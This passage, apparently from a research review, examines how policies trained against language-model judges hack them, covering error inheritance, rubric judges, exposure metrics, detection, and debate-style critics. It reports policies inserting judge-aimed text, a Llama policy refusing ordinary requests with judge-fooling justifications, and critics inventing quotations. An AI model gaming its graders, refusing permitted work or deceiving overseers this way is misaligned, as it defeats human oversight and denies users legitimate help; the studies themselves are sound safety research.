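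Inheritance still matters, but only when the judge is wrong, so the actual false-positive rate is the judge's error rate multiplied by the chance that its mistake matches the policy's. Here that chance was only about one in six (0.012/0.07), partly because an arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers. On four-option questions, the 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues found would give a false-positive rate of about 4% for a judge with the same accuracy, and 30% for one that is right half the time.

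Zhou attributes the improvement to freeing the judge from the influence of the answer it was shown. That is probably part of the explanation, but the judge may also have improved because it reasoned more. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation, so it may have written little or no reasoning before reaching a verdict, which makes it a poor example of a generative verifier. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems for itself had reasoning turned on and 2,048 tokens. A fairer test would give both judges the same token budget.

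The judge also had an unusual advantage over the policy because only the judge could reason. Both were the same model, but the judge solved 93% of problems with reasoning, while the policy solved about 20% without it. In ordinary training the policy would reason too, so a judge of equal ability would often fail on the problems where the policy needs help, and would reject correct answers because its own were wrong.

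Zhou's experiments on code show this limit. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated best. With the same model as judge, the acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.588. Requiring the judge to sketch its own solution before judging increased the gap to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same requirement reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

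In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold when they had each judge use its own answer as the reference. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. They warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalise a right answer for disagreeing with it.

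When used as a training reward, the judge that answered first accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from the Qwen policy over three short runs. Answering first prevented reward hacking in these runs, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

### When there is no single answer

Zhou's remedy depends on a yes-or-no check of whether the judge's answer matches the policy's. Two good essays on the same question may share hardly a sentence, so requiring a match would reject nearly every essay. If the judge instead accepted essays that resembled its own, it would reward the policy for sharing the judge's views and habits, which is the bias that Goel and colleagues measured.

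Lin and colleagues included writing prompts, but for these they used a recorded human preference as the right answer. The judge could guess in advance what people preferred, which is a much narrower task than deciding what a good essay would contain. When the judge used its own answer as a reference, its accuracy depended much more on whether that answer was right. This makes it easier to predict which judges will do well, but it also means that their misconceptions directly affect their verdicts.

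Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric instead. Before seeing any response, the judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reads the prompt, outlines what a strong answer needs to cover and lists likely failures. It then writes four to seven criteria that it can check separately, and only then compares two responses against them.

Setting the criteria before the judge reads a response stops a persuasive response from changing them. For example, a judge that has already decided a study needs a control group won't drop that requirement because a persuasive proposal omits one. But the response can still convince the judge that it meets a criterion when it doesn't.

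More importantly, the bound no longer holds. A wrong number passes Zhou's test only if the judge independently produces the same number, whereas many bad proposals can satisfy the same seven criteria. A proposal might have a control group, a large sample and a realistic budget, and still address a question that someone has already answered. If the judge's criteria omitted novelty, every such proposal would pass, however carefully the judge applied them.

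Model judges seem to leave out important criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) finds that they choose between responses less accurately with rubrics they write themselves than with rubrics written by people, and that more computation doesn't close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models capture some of the general intent of human rubrics for medical and research questions but miss many of the finer criteria. The model's rubrics came closer to the human ones when it was shown human rubrics for similar questions, which provide some outside information that more computation by the same judge cannot.

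Some parts of an essay or proposal do have answers that a judge could commit to first. It could calculate how many participants a study needs before reading the proposed number, or look up what earlier experiments found before reading the author's summary. Zhou's bound would apply again to these parts if the judge could usually get the answer right.

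## What happens when a model is trained to please a reasoning judge?

Karpathy guessed that a developer could train against a language-model judge for 10 or 20 steps before the policy found the judge's weaknesses. A judge that reasons at length before scoring might hold up longer, because it may catch tricks that a quick reading would miss. Liu and colleagues tested this by training policies for up to 1,200 steps, some against reasoning judges and others against non-reasoning ones.

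### Small judges that imitate a large one

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy isn't training on. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as a *gold-standard judge*, meaning they treated its scores as the truth. It scored responses to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train much smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

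The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a form of *distillation*. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81, where *s* is the gold-standard score and *ŝ* is the score from the judge being trained. For example, a judge that gives 6 when the gold-standard judge gave 9 receives a reward of 1 − 9/81, or 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the required format.

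Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on new prompts, with a small judge's scores as the only reward. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts but did not influence the training. Using a reasoning judge this way takes a lot of compute. The judge and the policy each had 32 processors, and 1,200 training steps took about five days.

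### High scores for bad answers

The policies hacked the non-reasoning judges at every size. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but the policies still hacked the judge. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for drifting from the original model, at four strengths with the largest judge, but this didn't prevent the hacking either.

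Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to work far better. The policies' gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the scores still fell, though less severely. Judged only by the scores with the two larger judges, the experiment would have been a clear success for the optimists.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text, aimed at the judge and not the user, that made the refusals look justified. It did this consistently across the 100 or so outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected. The gold-standard judge's instructions already required very poor marks for outputs designed to get a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed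 to detect it.

The outputs also fooled a different judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below only OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics. But a second Llama policy, which was trained with a judge that compares responses in pairs and also learned to deceive judges, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost matching o3 on both. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

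Kimi K2's high creative writing score came from the same benchmark. Reading a few dozen outputs can show whether a model writes well or deceives the grader, which a win rate from a model grader can't show by itself.

It's unclear how general the deception is. The Qwen policies didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models. The deception may also work less well on judges from other developers. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, and Liu and colleagues didn't use the benchmark's other standard judge, Google's Gemini 2.5.

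### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 fixed responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is multiplied by 100 here. Unless stated otherwise, the reasoning judges in the table learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
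|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell (hacking) |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell (hacking) |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Fell (hacking) |
| 8 billion, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.88 | Fell (hacking) |
| 8 billion, about 200 tokens | 85.99 | Better, but below the two judges that follow |
| 4 billion, long reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
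| 8 billion, about 980 tokens | 89.34 | Kept rising |

The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained against the two judges went in opposite directions. The non-reasoning judge reached the highest agreement in the table when it was given rubrics that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt, but the policies still hacked it.

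One likely reason is that a test on 738 responses was far too small to contain the outputs that mattered. Each training step used a batch of 1,024, so by step 700 a policy had produced over 700,000 responses, enough for a trick that occurs once in 100,000 responses to appear about seven times.

Distillation made the biggest difference among judges of similar accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter judge, trained without distillation, had almost the same agreement as the distilled 4-billion-parameter one, but policies trained against it hacked it much as policies hacked the non-reasoning judges. Using the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning, improved the policies only slightly, so reasoning alone was not enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from detailed supervision of how it reaches a verdict.

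A less encouraging explanation, which could also be true, is that a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b also learns to make its mistakes. Anything that fools the small judge would then tend to fool the large one, and the policy's gold-standard score would keep rising. A judge trained without the reasoning has flaws that the gold-standard judge doesn't share and can therefore expose.

### When the gold standard is wrong

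The finding that reasoning judges produce strong policies rests only on the gold-standard judge's scores. The experiment treats those scores as the truth, so it counts an output that deceives that judge as a good one. Gupta and Joshi describe the result as hacking that moved from the training judge to the gold-standard judge.

The result for non-reasoning judges is more trustworthy. The gold-standard judge's scores for policies trained with them fell, and it is hard to see why that would happen if the outputs were still improving. A developer who saw the fall could stop training and keep the highest-scoring version. With the distilled reasoning judges, the developer would have seen high scores from two judges and a public benchmark, and would have had no reason to stop.

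Some of the improvement in policies trained with reasoning judges may have been real. Their scores rose slowly for hundreds of steps before the sudden increase, and longer reasoning probably helped the judges resist simpler tricks. Human ratings of the policies at step 500, for example, would show how much they had improved, but Liu and colleagues report none.

### Is a stronger judge the answer?

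Math problems with a hidden answer key avoid this problem, since a policy can't make a wrong answer match the key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school problems against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It produced no reasoning, and the reward depended on how much more likely it was to output "Yes" than "No".

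Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. No pairing's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 percentage points at any point in training, although the judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance. The table shows the seven judges paired with the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of problems before training. AUC is the chance that the judge initially scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

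| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
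| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy did every step correctly until the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 0.054, so it probably failed to improve under the judges because of their errors. The smaller one gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so it might not have improved much with any judge. But its accuracy was still 32% after 150 steps with the answer key, so the weakest judges do seem to have caused its collapse to 2% or 9%.

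A developer might easily have missed all this, because the policies' accuracy on their training attempts rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. For example, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy in training rose from 51% to a peak of 74%. Training attempts are sampled at random, and Wang found that the policy's samples had mostly become more like the answer that was already its most probable. After 50 steps, the accuracy of its random samples had risen by 23 percentage points, while the accuracy of its most probable answers had risen by 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key.

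Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher initial AUC tended to be fooled less by the policy eventually trained against them (correlation −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size did not reliably predict this across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

Alternatively, the gap between the policy's ability and the judge's may matter more than the judge's ability alone. According to Wang, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, supports this view. If it were right, a weak policy with a mediocre judge could be as safe as a strong policy with a good one.

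Wang compared two such pairings. The first had a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the second had a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge. The gap in the judge's favour was larger in the first pairing, so that judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, the policy fooled it after about 26 steps, compared with 90 in the second pairing. Another comparison showed the same pattern, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy could. The case that worries people most, in which the policy is much more capable than its judge, therefore remains largely unresolved.

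Liu and colleagues' experiment also gives a reason not to rely on the gap. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama policy fooled a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model that it had never trained against.

### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of rubric criteria the judge had just started to credit that three frontier models unanimously rejected.

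On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until training ended. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

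The strong judge solved only part of the problem. The three frontier models compared the trained medical policy's responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

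The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, and under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A policy can therefore earn reward by adding relevant-looking material, even from a judge that applies the rubric perfectly. Model graders can be wrong too, so a comparison by doctors would be more convincing, but all three models agreed on the direction of the result.

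Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with a dozen different judges, then had three frontier models score the results. Models trained with a cheap judge scored on average only 1 to 3 points lower than those trained with the best judge tested. With Google's small open model Gemma 4 26B as the judge, the gap was about a point. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

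A judge's agreement with the frontier models was again only a rough guide to its effect on the policy. Agreement was enough to identify a very weak judge, but two judges with almost the same agreement on hard medical questions (an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect) led to very different results. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced one of the best policies, while a policy that started as a copy of Qwen3-8B and was trained with Qwen3-8B as the judge ended up worse than before training.

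These results conflict less with the others than the title suggests. Plesner and colleagues planned runs of only 101 steps, while the policies that deceived gpt-oss-120b didn't start succeeding until step 700 or later. They also didn't test specifically for reward hacking, and their scores come from language models using rubrics, the kind of grading that gave higher scores to the worse medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Cheap judges may be good enough for a short run, provided someone checks the results without the rubric.

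### Which errors do the damage

Gupta and Joshi's survey offers an explanation for why a verifier's accuracy predicts so little. They sort verifier errors by whether the policy can cause them, and find that this distinction matters more than how often the errors occur.

Random errors in rewards mostly slow learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on competition mathematics when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

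Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Using a correct checker on every tenth step reduced the harm from milder flaws, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the word. For essays or research proposals, the equivalent would be having experts grade half of the training data.

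Some errors are systematic, but the policy can't control them because they depend on the question. For example, a programming problem may come with tests that miss a common bug. Such tests raised one policy's training reward by 8.4 points without affecting its accuracy on new problems. Wrong reference answers did more harm. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

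An overall error rate mixes these three kinds of error. This may be why a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The evidence behind the classification is fairly narrow, though. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

An error that the policy could trigger does no harm until the policy learns to trigger it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a rubric judge, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. They tested four biases on each of two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases, starting after 68 to 478 steps.

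The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good responses. When the feature was about equally common in good and bad responses, exploitation began around step 70 to 120. When the odds of the feature appearing were only about half as high in good responses as in bad ones, exploitation took over 450 steps to begin, presumably because training on the real task discouraged the feature. Biases toward features that good responses often have may therefore be the most urgent to fix. For example, if a judge slightly overvalues confident prose, a policy would probably exploit this early, because many good essays are written confidently.

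This experiment gives another reason to be cautious about model graders. After one policy learned to exploit the bias towards self-praise, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, which is graded by a model, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

### Predicting what a policy will exploit

If a flaw in the judge matters only when the policy finds it, developers should test both. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose measuring each flaw's *exposure* before training. Exposure is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

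Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. One pattern appears in 2% of them, and the judge wrongly rewards it 60% of the time, or about three times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). Another appears in 0.5%, and the judge wrongly rewards it 95% of the time, or about once per step. The second is the more serious flaw in a test of the judge alone, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner because it is rewarded more often.

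Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 known patterns. The judges checked answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer. The policy began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only six. Exposure also separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones with an AUC of 0.974, against 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

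Accuracy was such a poor guide partly because one of the more accurate judges was easy to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned for verification with the model it came from. Fine-tuning raised its balanced accuracy from 0.933 to 0.979 but also made it accept some of the patterns much more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

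Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so an accepted response counts more than twice as much when the judge accepts two of eight as when it accepts five. A trick that fools the judge therefore affects training much more when the policy rarely succeeds honestly. This is a problem for using judges on difficult open-ended work, where a policy may seldom produce anything good at first.

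An important limitation of the method is that someone has to list the patterns in advance. Without help, the patterns also appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, and the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had to add them to the policy's earlier training data, and in the main runs the patterns made up about a quarter of that data. When they added only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, exposure still identified the one the policy exploited first in all six runs. But exposure could not have predicted a strategy like the one that fooled gpt-oss-120b unless someone had already thought of it.

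If nobody predicted a form of hacking, developers need to detect it during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses and scores from a training run, and Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six hacked runs. Moya and colleagues proved that the logs alone can't reveal wrong acceptances, but the agent also uses its own knowledge of what a good response looks like. A response that deceives most language models might therefore deceive the agent too.

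Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require another judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being told. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the three frontier models' scores, even though the weak judge's own scores kept rising. A developer could have used this to decide when to stop training. But the signal measures only progress on the rubric. With the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, while the policy's answers became worse in ways that the rubric didn't cover.

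## Can a trained critic protect a weaker judge?

As a policy becomes more capable, its mistakes get harder for a fixed judge to notice. Optimists reply that developers can use the policy itself to find those mistakes. If a model can write a convincing wrong answer, another copy of it may be able to explain what is wrong with the answer, and the judge then only has to assess the explanation.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debates in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on a criticism being easier to check than the work it criticises. For example, someone who couldn't check a long program might still run it on one input and see it fail. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle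 questions far too hard for it to answer alone.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. They also prove that wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes. In the cases they construct, a learner that would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number proportional to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. A comparable learner that sees the labels directly, with 100 of them wrong, can keep its mistakes fairly close to 100. These worst cases don't predict how debate works in practice, but a judge of essays or proposals will often be wrong.

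### One model in two roles

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at first, but the policy soon overtook it. Each round of training worked as follows:

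1. As the author, the policy reasons privately and then writes out a solution.
2. As the critic, the same policy reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The author's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

If six of the eight votes favour the author, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. If a sharper critique had turned three of those votes against the author, the author would have earned 0.375 and the critic 0.625. About half of each batch trains the author and half trains the critic, and both halves update the same weights. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

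The author learns more mathematics from this only if critiques remove more votes from wrong solutions than from right ones. Suppose that without a critic, a correct but untidy solution gets five votes and a polished wrong one gets seven, so training favours the wrong one. If critiques remove one vote from the correct solution and five from the wrong one, they end up with four and two, and training favours the correct one. But if critiques remove four votes from each, the wrong solution still leads by three votes to one, and training still favours it.

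After training, the developers keep only the author's first solution and discard the rest of the debate. The team's post about the work compares the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. The team accepts that the critic may lie, as long as the author ends up writing correct solutions.

### Results on mathematics

Without a critic, the policy hacked the judge in the usual way. Its reward kept rising even after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but reached a slightly higher peak and stayed close to it.

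| Source of the author's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63), or about 45%, of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The gain is only about two percentage points, and the 45% estimate is based on three runs without a critic, four with one (under slightly different settings) and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that the peak with a critic is really higher, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

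The plateau matters more than the peak because finding the peak requires an answer key. On a judgment-heavy task, a developer without one could easily train past the peak.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.61. If the policy then learns to get 27 of the wrong solutions accepted, the judge accepts 90% of both right and wrong solutions and its MCC falls to 0, even though 66 of its 100 verdicts are correct.

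Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. By 60% through training, almost every solution contained text aimed at swaying the judge. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the author didn't develop the same tricks.

Tricks that fool a judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the policy trained with the judge showed a smaller gap in reward. They suggest that a trick that works on one problem tends to work on others, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a policy's behaviour on many more.

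The opposed rewards influenced behavior more than the prompts did. In most runs, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but later almost stopped, because it earned reward only for votes against the author. Training also overrode the prompt when the researchers told the author to give wrong answers, and the author's accuracy recovered to a similar peak.

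### Weaker judges and longer critiques

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy quickly fooled this judge. A critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the author reply to the critique slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply made no difference, probably because that judge was already staying accurate with the critic alone.

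This is encouraging for anyone who expects to supervise models more capable than the judge, but the debates were poor. The author's solutions improved even though the critic mostly bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations, and the author's replies relied on emphatic language and accusations.

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the author's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding the limit. They think players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

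A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A hundred words are enough to say that step 4 of a solution divides by zero, but may be too few to explain why a proposed experiment can't distinguish between two hypotheses, and a judge might need that explanation to see the problem. So the word limit that made debate work on mathematics could do more harm on proposals.

Classifying solutions correctly and convincing the judge also turned out to be separate skills. The critic learned to classify a fixed model's solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for accuracy. It learned only slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed.

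A critic can show that a proof fails by finding a bad step. The mathematics problems made the critic's job harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. In other respects, mathematics is easier than most open-ended work, since every answer in the experiment was either right or wrong.

Debate training also mainly targets exploitation and may do little about inheritance. The author and critic share the same weights, and the judge comes from the same model family. If all three have the same misconception, the critic is unlikely to object to it.

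### When does criticism help a judge?

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained an author and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The author's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute this partly to the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used. Their starting model could already solve most of these, so they had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

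Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because right answers still scored higher on average than wrong ones. For example, if spurious critiques lead the judge to reject 60% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, right answers score 0.4 on average and wrong ones 0.1. A critic that keeps getting better at misleading the judge could eventually eliminate this difference.

Opposed incentives can also fail in other forms of debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in a related game on long documents, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

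Earlier work mostly looked at whether debate makes the judge more accurate, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this without training any model. A strong model answered a problem, and a second copy of that model decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged the answer. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics to their tests on code and logic puzzles.

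The table shows the judge's macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything does badly.

| Task, stronger model and judge | Answer only | With author's defence | With one critique | With full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
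| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120b and 20b | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120b and 20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.625 → 0.575 |

(The arrow in the last row marks the drop in the judge's score when the debate continued past the first critique.)

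One critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points over judging the answer alone in the first four rows, and changed it by no more than about 2 points in the others. Further replies added little in any row. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with the answer alone as with debate. Elasky and colleagues also count this case as a success because debate beat the author's unopposed defence of its answer, but that defence had misled the judge.

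When critiques helped in the original experiments on code and logic, they mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points compared with the unopposed defence, while the rate at which the judge rejected right answers changed little. Elasky and colleagues found that critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique instead of just summarising it. The smaller gpt-oss model failed the second condition on code. It did its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique.

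In all five of the original pairings, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, but critiques didn't help in two of them. A generation-verification gap was therefore not enough to make critiques useful. The critic's advantage over the judge predicted the results better, though five pairings can't establish a general rule.

Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic too much. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often accepting the critic's view without checking it. That works if the critic is honest, and their critic had no incentive to mislead. The debate researcher Julian Michael commented that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader".

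Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a critic with opposed incentives, using selection as a cheap substitute for training. For each of 28 problems, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. They then selected the solutions that scored best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no measurable difference.

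| Study | Critic's incentive | What the researchers optimised | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Votes against the author | Author and critic, by training | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Wells and colleagues | Votes against the author | Author and critic, by training | Accuracy rose, but the critic misled the judge |
| Elasky and colleagues | None, and it could agree | Nothing | Critiques helped some judges |
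| Gould and colleagues | Votes against the author | Author and critic, by selection | A critic helped, but a stronger one added little |

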